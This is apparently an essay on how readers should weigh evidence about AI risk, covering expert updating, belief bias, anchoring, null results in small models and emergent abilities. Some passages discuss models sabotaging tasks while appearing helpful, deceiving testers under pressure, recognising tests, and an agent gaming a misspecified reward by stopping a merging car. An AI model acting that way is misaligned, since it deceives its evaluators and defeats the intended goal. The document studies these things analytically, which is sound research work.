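The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift can't be explained by their having more room to rise. Their confidence in their answers also rose most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of genuine updating. But a persuasive speaker might equally raise both in people who know little about the subject.

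When an expert hardly reacts to a familiar argument, the survey cannot distinguish whether they had already taken it into account or are simply stubborn. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the counterarguments Kestin raised during the 35-minute conversation, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. This is little more than a guess, since only two experts changed their estimates.

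The audience was also unusual, since about 180 people chose to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Around half of them completed both surveys, and nobody surveyed them again weeks later. Their initial median estimate of 50% was ten times what AI Impacts found among AI researchers, although the Harvard question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents rated their own familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion could have changed their idea of what counts as expertise. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote the book, and he wrote the survey paper with Greg Kestin, who led the conversation. The polling was anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker may still feel some pressure to agree.

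### How far psychologists move after a replication

Telling consistent experts from stubborn ones requires evidence that is new even to experts. Psychology offers such evidence because large teams have repeated many of its well-known experiments, with results nobody could have known in advance. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, followed 1,096 psychologists, all graduate students or more senior, through such replications.

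Each participant read summaries of three published social psychology studies and gave the probability that each effect was real, meaning that the groups differed by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Between 12 and 18 months later, once the replication results were public, the participants read a summary of each available result and gave a new probability without being reminded of their old one. McDiarmid calculated what a perfect user of Bayes' rule would have concluded from each person's starting beliefs and the new data.

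At the start, a randomly chosen group also saw the replication plans and said what they would believe after each of six possible results. The table compares their predictions with the average answers of all participants.

| Direction of the replication evidence | Before | After | Predicted in advance | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should lower confidence | 63% | 28% | 31% | 5% |
| Should raise confidence | 68% | 80% | 70% | 97% |

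The psychologists changed their beliefs in the right direction and by a lot, making about 60% of the change the model implied when the evidence was unfavourable and about 40% when it was favourable. Judging roughly from the averages, they treated unfavourable evidence with a likelihood ratio of 31 to 1 as if it were about 4 to 1, and favourable evidence of 18 to 1 as if it were about 2 to 1. These shortfalls are larger than the card-deck experiments would suggest, since the curve fitted to those experiments would turn 31 into about 9 and 18 into about 7.

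Part of the difference is probably justified. A participant who sees a playing card has no reason to doubt it, whereas a replication may differ from the original study in ways that matter, and McDiarmid's model assumes that it tests exactly the same effect. But doubts about the replications do not seem to explain everything. When psychologists gave a replication the highest quality rating and saw only minor differences from the original, they still ended at 17% when the model reached 4%, and at 83% when it reached 98%. The model also relies on a guess about the shape of each person's beliefs, based on two answers, though McDiarmid argues that no reasonable change to that guess would remove the shortfall.

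Psychologists showed little sign of protecting their favourite findings. Those who had been confident in an effect were hardly more likely than others to find fault with a replication after learning that it had contradicted their expectations. Those who most wanted an effect to hold up lowered their estimates more than others did, mainly because they had started higher. Compared with people who had the same starting estimate, they lowered theirs slightly less. Participants who considered themselves experts on confirmation bias updated no better than anyone else, but those who scored higher on a measure of intellectual humility moved their estimates slightly further in the right direction.

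The predictions suggest that asking researchers in advance how a result would affect them could be useful. These psychologists predicted their reactions to bad news within three percentage points and underestimated their reactions to good news by ten. But some may have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and deliberately changed theirs. Their task was also much easier than judging what a paper on AI implies about risk, because a replication tests the same claim again and involves no chain of further assumptions. AI researchers would probably change their estimates of AI risk less after one paper than these psychologists changed theirs of a single effect.

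### Rating agreeable results as better

Other studies of scientists have found more bias than McDiarmid did. In 1993 the psychologist Jonathan Koehler published two experiments on whether scientists judge a study's quality by its result. In the first, he gave 297 graduate students in the sciences background material that led them to hold weak or strong beliefs about two invented issues, then showed them studies of low or high quality. The students rated a study more favourably when its findings matched their new belief, and this effect was larger when the belief was strong. MacCoun (1998) reviews both experiments and related work in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*.

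The other experiment used participants' real beliefs. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. About 74 parapsychologists (38%) and 39 sceptics (30%) replied. They evaluated a realistic, made-up report of a telepathy experiment. Koehler varied the result and the quality of the methods, for example how well the experiment separated the sender from the receiver and whether the judges knew the right answer. Both groups gave better ratings to reports that agreed with them. This tendency appeared somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant.

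In *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning*, Kaplan (2009) summarises Koehler's explanation that scientists assume a study was done properly when they like its findings and look for problems when they do not. Michael Mahoney had found evidence for this in 1977, when he sent specialists in behaviour modification a manuscript whose methods were always the same but whose results varied. They rated the methods more highly when the results supported their own approach. The manuscript also contained an accidental typing error that mattered technically, and reviewers who disliked the results were significantly more likely to notice it.

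Readers with this bias miss flaws in papers they agree with, so the papers they trust gradually come to favour their initial views. The bias does not always make a reader less accurate, and Mahoney's unhappy reviewers were right about the error. Scientific training may not prevent the bias. In their conference poster *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) reported that prior beliefs influenced psychological scientists' ratings of invented findings more than undergraduates' ratings, even though only the scientists, who were graduate students and faculty, recognised weak experimental results as weak.

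The contrast with McDiarmid may be due to the people studied as much as the method. Koehler's second experiment dealt with a dispute between committed camps, while most psychologists probably have no strong feelings about any given finding in social psychology. MacCoun notes that people with extreme attitudes reliably rate evidence they agree with as better, but that this tendency is hard to reproduce among people with moderate attitudes. If the same is true of AI, the tendency should be strongest among researchers who are sure that catastrophe will or will not happen, and weakest among the many who have barely thought about it.

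Some evidence can push two camps in opposite directions. In several studies that MacCoun describes, Scott Plous gave people accounts of a technological breakdown that had stopped short of disaster. Supporters of the technology felt safer because the safeguards had held, and opponents felt less safe because something had gone wrong. A paper in which testers catch a model deceiving them can be read in the same two ways. MacCoun is more cautious about the general claim that mixed evidence drives opponents further apart. That claim became famous after a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read one study on each side and reported becoming more extreme. Several later experiments found this effect only when people described how their own views had changed.

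### When it is reasonable to discount a surprising paper

Readers can reasonably trust a paper less because its result surprises them, so two readers with different prior beliefs can disagree about its quality without either making a mistake. Suppose a sceptic gives a claim about AI a 5% chance of being true and a believer gives it 95%. Before seeing the results of an experiment testing the claim, both are 80% sure that the experiment is sound. A sound experiment would give a positive result 90% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false, and a flawed one would give a positive result half the time either way. If the result is positive, Bayes' rule lowers the sceptic's confidence that the experiment is sound from 80% to 43% and raises the believer's to 87%.

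They should still agree about how strongly the result supports the claim. For both of them the likelihood ratio is

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82 / 0.14 ≈ 5.9

so the sceptic should go from 5% to about 24%. Bias enters if the sceptic first decides that the paper is probably flawed because of its result, and then uses that lower opinion to work out how much the result should count. Putting 43% into the formula in place of 80% reduces the likelihood ratio to about 2.2 and leaves the sceptic at 10%. They have used their prior twice. Lord and colleagues made a similar criticism of their students, whose main failing in their view was to treat evidence they had already filtered through a belief as new support for it.

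Kaplan points out that relying on one's previous view is reasonable if that view rests on evidence. A sceptic about telepathy can appeal to a great deal of physics. Someone who puts AI risk near zero or near certainty has mostly arguments and analogies, so they have less justification for dismissing a well-run experiment because its result is surprising.

Two readers can also reach different verdicts because they care about different mistakes. MacCoun gives a rule for the probability at which a person should accept a claim:

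threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Someone who thinks that missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on a claim once its probability reaches 10%, while someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should wait for 50%. A person who put the probability at 24% after the experiment would therefore act under the first threshold but not the second. MacCoun stresses that different thresholds justify different decisions, but not different readings of how strong the evidence is. A researcher who demands more proof because a false alarm would damage the field should still report 24% when asked for a probability.

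The timing of an objection helps to separate fair doubts from convenient ones. McDiarmid argues that readers can more easily justify updating only a little if they identified a study's weaknesses before knowing its results. Readers of AI papers can read the methods first and write down what each possible result would show. They can also ask whether fixing a supposed flaw would change their minds. Kaplan interviewed ten undergraduates who had taken a statistics course, and nearly all of them found the results of a telepathy study unbelievable. One objected that the receivers had chosen among only four pictures or film clips and suggested using 30. With 30, a success rate of 6% would have been as statistically significant as the original result, yet some of the students wanted rates of 45% to 95% before they would believe in telepathy.

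Simply trying to be fair seems to achieve little. In a 1985 experiment that MacCoun describes, Lord and colleagues told some participants to be as unbiased as possible, but this did not remove the bias. The bias disappeared when they told participants to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had produced the opposite result. A sceptic who dismisses an experiment on deception because the prompts were artificial could ask whether they would have accepted the same prompts if the model had told the truth.

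## How readers draw conclusions from weak results in small models

Even after judging an experiment fairly, a reader has to decide what it implies about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers often test models that are smaller or older than the ones people worry about, and many of the results are weak. Some are *null results*, where the researchers looked for a failure and did not find it. Others are failures that appeared only in a contrived setting. How much either kind should change a reader's estimate of AI risk depends on what the reader expects to happen as models grow in *scale* (their size and the computation and data used to train them).

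### A null result, worked through

Suppose a laboratory tests a small model for a dangerous failure, such as sabotaging a task while appearing to help, and finds nothing. A reader wants to know whether large future models will have the failure. Before the test, they divide their credence among three possibilities:

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of a null result | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
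| Absent at every scale | 50% | 95% | 0.475 | 59% |
| Present at every scale | 20% | 20% | 0.040 | 5% |
| Present only at large scale | 30% | 95% | 0.285 | 36% |

The chance of a null result is 95% rather than 100% when the small model lacks the failure, because tests sometimes give false alarms. The products add up to 0.80, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. The posteriors in the last two rows add up to about 41%, which is the reader's new credence that the failure occurs at large scale, down from 50%.

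The null result nearly rules out a failure that is present at every scale. It can't distinguish a failure that never appears from one that appears only in larger models, because a small model would probably pass the test in both cases. The odds between those two possibilities therefore stay at 5 to 3.

Now take a reader who also starts at 50% but forgets that a failure might appear only at large scale. They treat the whole 50% as credence in a failure that the small model would already have, and their posterior is

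(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Both readers have applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same result, but one's estimate of the risk is now more than twice the other's. Arguing about the quality of the experiment would not resolve this difference, because they already agree on that.

The 20% chance of missing a real failure depends on how often the failure occurs and how many times the researchers ran the test. If a model misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, 20 runs will miss it 82% of the time, and it takes about 160 runs to bring that down to 20%. If the table used 82% instead of 20%, the null result would lower the first reader's credence only from 50% to 49%. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reports that even experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and greatly overestimated how well such results would replicate.

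### Null results at increasing scales

Repeating the test on the same small model soon stops being useful, but testing larger models can keep changing the reader's estimate. Suppose the laboratory has four models, each ten times the size of the one before, and the future system is larger than all of them. The reader divides their 30% probability of a failure that appears only in models larger than the first equally among four cases, giving 7.5% each to the failure first appearing in the second model, the third, the fourth and the future system.

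| Null results so far | All on the smallest model | On models of increasing size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 38% | 33% |
| 3 | 38% | 25% |
| 4 | 38% | 16% |

The credence in the left-hand column can't fall below 37.5%, however many times the smallest model passes, because that is the credence left after the reader rules out a failure present at every scale. In the right-hand column, each test also rules out most of the chance that the failure begins at the size tested. After four null results, most of the remaining credence is in a failure that begins only in models larger than any tested.

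These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. If all four tests share a flaw, such as a scenario so artificial that any capable model would recognise it as a test, four null results could provide little more evidence than one. Larger models might also be better at recognising tests. The chance of missing a failure would then grow with scale, and the figures in the right-hand column would fall more slowly.

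### A positive result in an artificial setting

If the small model had failed the original test, the first reader's credence would have risen from 50% to 87.5%. This large update depends on the test's 5% false alarm rate. Suppose the researchers instead pressured the model by telling it to pursue a goal at any cost and making deception the only way to succeed. A model with the failure might then deceive 90% of the time, and one without it 60% of the time. A positive result would then raise the reader's credence only to about 55%.

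A null result in the same setting would lower the estimate to 41%, just as in the ordinary test. Pressure therefore makes a finding of deception much less informative, because almost any model would deceive under that pressure. A null result remains about as informative as before, because the model has stayed honest in a harder test.

A positive result is stronger evidence if the model still deceives when the researchers rerun the experiment without pressuring it, or if small changes to the wording make no difference. Trying many settings and publishing the one that worked weakens the evidence. With a 5% false-alarm rate, someone who tries 20 independent settings has a 64% chance of at least one positive result even if the model has no such failure. Readers can rarely see how many settings the researchers abandoned, so it helps when a paper reports them. The strength of the evidence also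 depends on the claim being tested. One artificial example is enough to refute the claim that models cannot form a deceptive plan at all, but it provides almost no information about how often they would do so in ordinary use.

A vivid transcript may change a reader's estimate of AI risk more than its content justifies. Tversky and Kahneman asked people for the probability that a man called Dick was an engineer, given that he came from a group with either 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. With no description of him, people correctly answered 70% or 30%. When they read a sketch that contained nothing relevant to his job, they answered 50% in both cases, ignoring the proportions they had been given. A reader with a well-grounded low estimate of AI risk could similarly disregard it after reading a model's disturbing but heavily prompted monologue.

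### Anchoring on the models at hand

A reader who remembers all the possibilities may still anchor on what they have just read and make an estimate too close to it. Members of the public probably did this when they saw examples of probabilities before estimating the risk of extinction. Tversky and Kahneman describe adjustment from a starting point as one of three mental shortcuts that usually work well but cause systematic errors. In their best-known experiment, which Bornmann and Ganser (2025) recount in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

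In another of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have worked out the first few steps and then adjusted upwards by too little. Extrapolating from small models resembles this task more than it resembles the wheel experiment, because the first steps of a calculation contain real information and the mistake is to adjust too little from them.

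Anchoring is one of the better-established effects in psychology. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after correction for publication bias. But it also found signs that the effect shrinks or disappears when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate. The wheel of fortune result may therefore not be typical. A number that seems relevant, such as a failure rate in a published paper, probably influences estimates more than a random number does.

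Much of the evidence on anchoring in experts comes from law. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals shifted their sentences toward a prosecutor's demand even when they had set that demand themselves by throwing dice. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie studied more than 600 judges from three countries and found that misleading reference numbers affected trial judges' decisions in hypothetical cases. Expertise may still offer some protection. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* describes two preregistered experiments that varied people's expertise before a perceptual estimation task, and the experts anchored less than the novices. Expertise probably helps less with AI risk, since nobody has been able to practise estimating it and then learn the right answer.

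Bornmann and Ganser's study comes closest to the situation of a researcher reading a paper. They asked scientists to rate the quality of papers they had once cited, on a scale from 1 to 100, and 12,041 replied. Some first had to say whether the paper deserved a higher or lower score than their access code for the questionnaire, which was a random number. The code had a small but statistically significant effect on their ratings. The paper's citation count had hardly any effect when shown in the same way, although it might be relevant to quality. An earlier study by the same group found no effect when respondents merely typed the code in, so people may have to compare a number with their own judgement before it influences them. Fewer than 3% of the scientists who received the survey answered it, but those who did were rating work in their own areas, where one would expect them to be hard to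 sway.

Warnings about anchoring don't seem to help much. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, participants learned about anchoring beforehand and were told to resist it, but it still appeared on 14 of 18 questions. The study also could not reliably measure how prone each person was to anchoring, so a researcher has no good way to find out whether they are resistant.

None of these experiments asked AI researchers to extrapolate from small models to large ones. A small model's failure rate is also evidence that readers should give some weight, so an estimate close to that rate does not necessarily show anchoring. To demonstrate the bias, an experimenter would have to show that a starting figure moves readers' estimates further than the information in it justifies.

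### Two outdated starting figures

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast AI progress over the year. The survey was an accidental test because two of its starting figures were out of date for at least some participants, as the research group Epoch AI found when it analysed the answers.

One of the survey's reference numbers was the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, which it first gave as 55%. OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 71.7%, but the organisers didn't update their reference numbers until several weeks after the survey's release. Some participants who expected slow progress reasoned from the 55% figure, which is consistent with anchoring. Yet the median forecast was 88% and the actual score at the end of the year was 80.9%, so the group as a whole moved too far from 55%.

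The other was the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, when the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Here the forecasts did stay too close to a low starting number, but most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have turned $6.4 billion into only about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall at most. Epoch AI's own estimate of that share is lower. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion.

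The survey is weak evidence for anchoring because both starting figures were too low, yet one forecast came out too high and the other too low. The figures did have some influence, but this could have happened without bias, since someone who had reason to trust an outdated number and tripled it would get an outdated answer. Only randomly assigning different starting figures could separate anchoring from reasonable trust in the figures.

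The survey still gives readers of technical papers a practical reason to check the date of a tested model before calculating anything from its failure rate. The developer may have since replaced the model, in which case even a reader who reasons perfectly will reach an outdated estimate.

### Steinhardt's reference points

If readers rely too much on existing models, they need something else to reason from. Jacob Steinhardt, whose posts the machine-learning researchers in the 2022 pilot liked best, proposes several alternatives. *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (Steinhardt, 2022) uses "anchor" to mean a class of things that resemble future AI systems and can help predict them. The word does not refer to a bias here.

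Steinhardt considers current systems a good first reference point, but they give no warning of *emergence*, the appearance at larger scale of abilities or failures that smaller models did not show. Humans are another reference point. Someone can list what people do well and current models do badly, and expect sufficiently advanced models to do those things too, although the list does not show when. Such comparisons are risky because they are very persuasive but have at best a mixed record in machine learning. One commenter disagreed, arguing that those who expected AI to resemble the brain had predicted the success of neural networks. Steinhardt replied that humanity is a single data point and that intuitions about people already influence how everyone thinks about intelligent machines.

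Steinhardt's remaining reference point is the thought experiment, especially about what a perfect optimiser would do. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI, which is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Steinhardt values such ideas because they seem strange to people who work with current systems, and so can reveal problems that the other two reference points miss. But they leave out most of what researchers know about real neural networks, for example that these often generalise in natural ways and train smoothly. Steinhardt thinks this makes people who rely on thought experiments too pessimistic. Thought experiments also tend to get details wrong. Early ones involved a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, but there will probably be many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

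A thought experiment can also supply the possibility that the forgetful reader left out. Steinhardt asks what would happen if an AI agent learned mostly while in use, from the material in front of it, rather than during training. Its behaviour might then depend less on what its trainers rewarded and more on its own drives, such as a drive to gather information. This change could be sudden, because learning in use is fast. A test of a small model that works for five minutes at a time would not detect this.

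In *Anchor weights for ML*, Steinhardt gives current systems a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3. He thinks giving thought experiments twice the weight of current systems would also be defensible, but a five-to-one ratio in either direction would not. The choice of weights can matter more than any single paper. Suppose a reader estimates a 10% chance of some failure from current systems and a 70% chance from thought experiments. Averaging the two with Steinhardt's weights gives 30%, while five-to-one ratios give 20% or 60%, depending on which gets more weight. A commenter objected that general weights mean little without a specific question, since future systems will resemble humans in some ways and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific disagreements are better, but wanted a quick way to reveal hidden ones.

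### How far findings carry over

In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems, including small models, can reveal a lot about future ones, even though some important failures will be absent from every existing system. His main example is the *adversarial example*, an input with tiny changes that cause a model to make a gross mistake. Researchers discovered these in 2013. Neural networks had changed a great deal by the time Steinhardt wrote, but every kind still had the weakness, and the same partial remedy helped in all of them.

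Steinhardt also points to biology. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria, although many colleagues thought these viruses were too simple to be informative. Their discoveries helped to found molecular biology, and most of what biologists learned from bacteria also applied to humans, who have some 30 trillion cells. One might object that all living things share ancestors, unlike neural networks. Steinhardt partly accepts this but replies that the reason a finding generalises is often obvious only in hindsight. A commenter objected that those biologists already knew a lot about humans, which seems to me harder to answer. Aliens who had seen only bacteria might wrongly conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two.

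In each of these examples, researchers found something in a simple system and later found it in complex ones. None of the examples involves something that was absent from a simple system and stayed absent in complex ones. So they give readers a reason to think that a failure found in a small model will persist in larger ones, but much less reason to be reassured by a null result.

### When "it will appear at scale" is an excuse

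Critics of people who worry about AI can fairly complain that "it will appear at scale" explains away any null result. In the worked example, the null result in the small model did not favor the view that the failure never appears over the view that it appears only in larger models. That reasoning is legitimate because a null result was expected under both views. It becomes an excuse when the believer changes the prediction after each test.

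The table of increasing scales shows how much this distorts a reader's estimate. A reader who spread their credence evenly over the four later sizes should be at 16% after four null results. If they instead respond to each null result by moving the whole 30% to sizes nobody has tested, they will stay at about 38%, as if the laboratory had tested only the smallest model. Someone could honestly hold that view if they had said from the beginning that the failure would begin beyond all four models. But they can't take credit for predicting that it would begin earlier and then keep the same estimate when it doesn't.

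A testable version of the prediction has to specify the failure, the test that would reveal it and the range in which it should begin. Model size may be the wrong measure for that range. If Steinhardt's thought experiment is right, the important quantity is how much an agent learns while in use, and researchers could vary that in a model of fixed size. The prediction also needs a probability, so that readers can work out how much the next result should change their estimate. Suppose the reader from the worked example assigns 24 of their 30 percentage points to the failure first appearing in the second model. After a null result on the first model, their estimate is 41%, as before. A null result on the second would lower it to 19%, and a positive result would raise it to 90%.

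Researchers can't use this approach to test the view that AI systems will behave well until they are powerful enough to misbehave. Steinhardt concedes that measurements would be unreliable for a deceptive system much smarter than people, and thinks researchers should avoid creating one by watching how training shapes a model long before that point. The view may still be true, but researchers have to estimate its probability from arguments about incentives and training.

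## What changes as models grow

Researchers have compared small and large language models for years, so they can judge partly from evidence how likely a failure is to begin only at large scale. They describe a model's size by its number of *parameters*, the adjustable values inside it. As models grow, their text prediction improves smoothly and fairly regularly. Their scores on particular tasks change much less regularly, and a dangerous ability or failure would show up in those scores.

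### Prediction loss

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gives the correct token a probability q, its *loss* on that token is −ln q, so the loss is 0.69 when q is 50% and 0.11 when q is 90%. The average loss over a large body of text follows what researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Researchers estimate E and the other constants by training models of several sizes.

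Many researchers had concluded that scaling laws are unreliable in models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute most of this unreliability to poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 256 combinations, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters gave accurate predictions up to 268 million. Small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A disappointing result in a very small model may therefore be due more to its settings than to its size.

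Even a well-fitted scaling law is reliable only over a limited range. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different value of E. A good forecast of loss is also not enough to forecast behaviour. Their paper cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

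### The dispute over emergent abilities

The gap between loss and task scores became a major topic in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted Steinhardt's definition of emergence and listed dozens of abilities that only larger language models had shown. On an exam covering 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

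In one case, researchers misread a null result. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason, and proposed trying a different design at a similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. The earlier evidence had fitted the view that models of this type could not do the task, but PaLM's result showed that view was wrong.

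In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, the test gives no credit unless every token is right, and the model gets each token right with probability c. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability c²⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
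|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6 | 0.08% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Increasing per-token accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the score from about 12% to 82%. Going from 70% to 80% removes as many errors as going from 80% to 90%, but the score hardly changes, and the change is too small to show up on a short test. A model in the first row of the table would most likely get none of 100 questions right, so a reader would see a score of zero.

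Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden improvements in larger models depend on how performance is measured. They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The sudden improvement became gradual when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed examples of emergent abilities. More than 92% of those claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives full marks if the model ranks the right option first. They also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by scoring them harshly.

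### What the reply leaves standing

The arithmetic explains how steady progress can produce a jump, but the jump may still be what matters. A program with one wrong token may not run. Someone who wants to know whether a model could carry out a 20-step cyberattack needs the chance that all 20 steps succeed, and that chance goes from negligible to likely over a fairly narrow range of success rates per step. A reader estimating AI risk can get warning from the score for each step while the score for the whole task is still zero, so a paper that reports only the whole-task score omits much of the evidence.

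Smooth progress can still be hard to forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored answers that models had already given. To forecast a future model's score, a researcher would have to predict its accuracy per token, and long answers magnify any error in that prediction. If the forecast is 99% and the true figure is 98%, the predicted score for a 20-token answer is 82% when it should be 67%. For a 200-token answer, it is 13% when it should be 1.8%. The formula behind these figures also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, therefore claimed much more than the experiments had shown when it presented their work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

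Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in small models whose scores were flat, but said this did not let them predict at what size the scores would jump. They also argued that strict scoring of long answers could not explain jumps on multiple-choice tests. That argument is weaker, since multiple-choice answers are also marked either right or wrong. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead scored Google's LaMDA models using the probability they gave to each option, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

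### Thresholds that survive a change of scoring

Some jumps do seem to survive. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, which were English and Chinese versions of school-style exams and mathematical word problems, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. For the two exams, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer, which has no cut-off, and the threshold remained. (A second continuous measure had already begun to improve above the threshold, although they argue that this need not reflect better answers.)

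Models of different sizes had almost the same scores when they had the same loss. A small model that trains for long enough can therefore substitute for a larger one that trains less, and loss predicts ability better than size does. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result for a simple recall task, where all but the smallest model acquired an ability at about the same loss. But this holds only for models trained on the same text. The figure of 2.2 comes from one mixture of English and Chinese, so a reader can't apply it to another company's model.

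Whether a model acquires an ability can also depend on chance in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in the random numbers used in training fell into two groups on an addition task, one much better than the other, and the gap remained under a continuous measure. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such clusters as evidence that some discontinuities remain when the metric changes. If one run in ten develops an ability or a failure, an experiment with a single run will miss it 90% of the time, and the researchers may wrongly conclude that the model is too small to develop it.

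Several groups have tried to predict jumps in ability. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that could not do a task and trained them further on it (*fine-tuning*), which makes the ability appear in smaller models. By varying the amount of fine-tuning, they could sometimes predict whether a model trained with up to four times the computation would have the ability without fine-tuning. Predictions over that range are useful, but the range is too short to have predicted from GPT-3 that a PaLM model would solve Word in Context.

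A more recent method uses a neural network instead of a simple formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained one on the records of publicly available models to predict how accuracy on a task will develop. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve, and it worked on kinds of model absent from its training data. But a low average error can still include a few large misses, which would matter most to someone worried about catastrophe.

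*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects to how the dispute is framed. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a system reorganises so that a simpler description can predict its behaviour, as the laws of fluids can replace tracking every molecule. Sudden improvement is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of emergence. For example, a computer program may fail until someone adds the last line, but that isn't emergence. On this view, researchers have to look inside a network to learn whether a jump in its scores reflects a new way of working.

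A smaller model is a good guide to a larger one if the larger one does the same thing with fewer errors. If the larger model works differently, it may also fail differently. This distinction matters more for predicting the next jump in ability than for judging the last one, because a model that suddenly becomes able to write working malware is dangerous whatever has happened inside it.

### Failures that grow with ability

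The work described so far is mostly about abilities. Failures can change differently as models grow, because a more capable system may be better at doing the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in simulations where the reward differed slightly from the real goal. In one simulation, where cars had to merge onto a motorway, the agents were meant to keep journeys short but were rewarded for average speed. Agents with small networks let the merging car join the traffic. Those with larger networks scored better by stopping it on the slip road, where it did not delay the other cars but never finished its journey. Tests of the small agents would not have revealed this strategy, because those agents did not use it.

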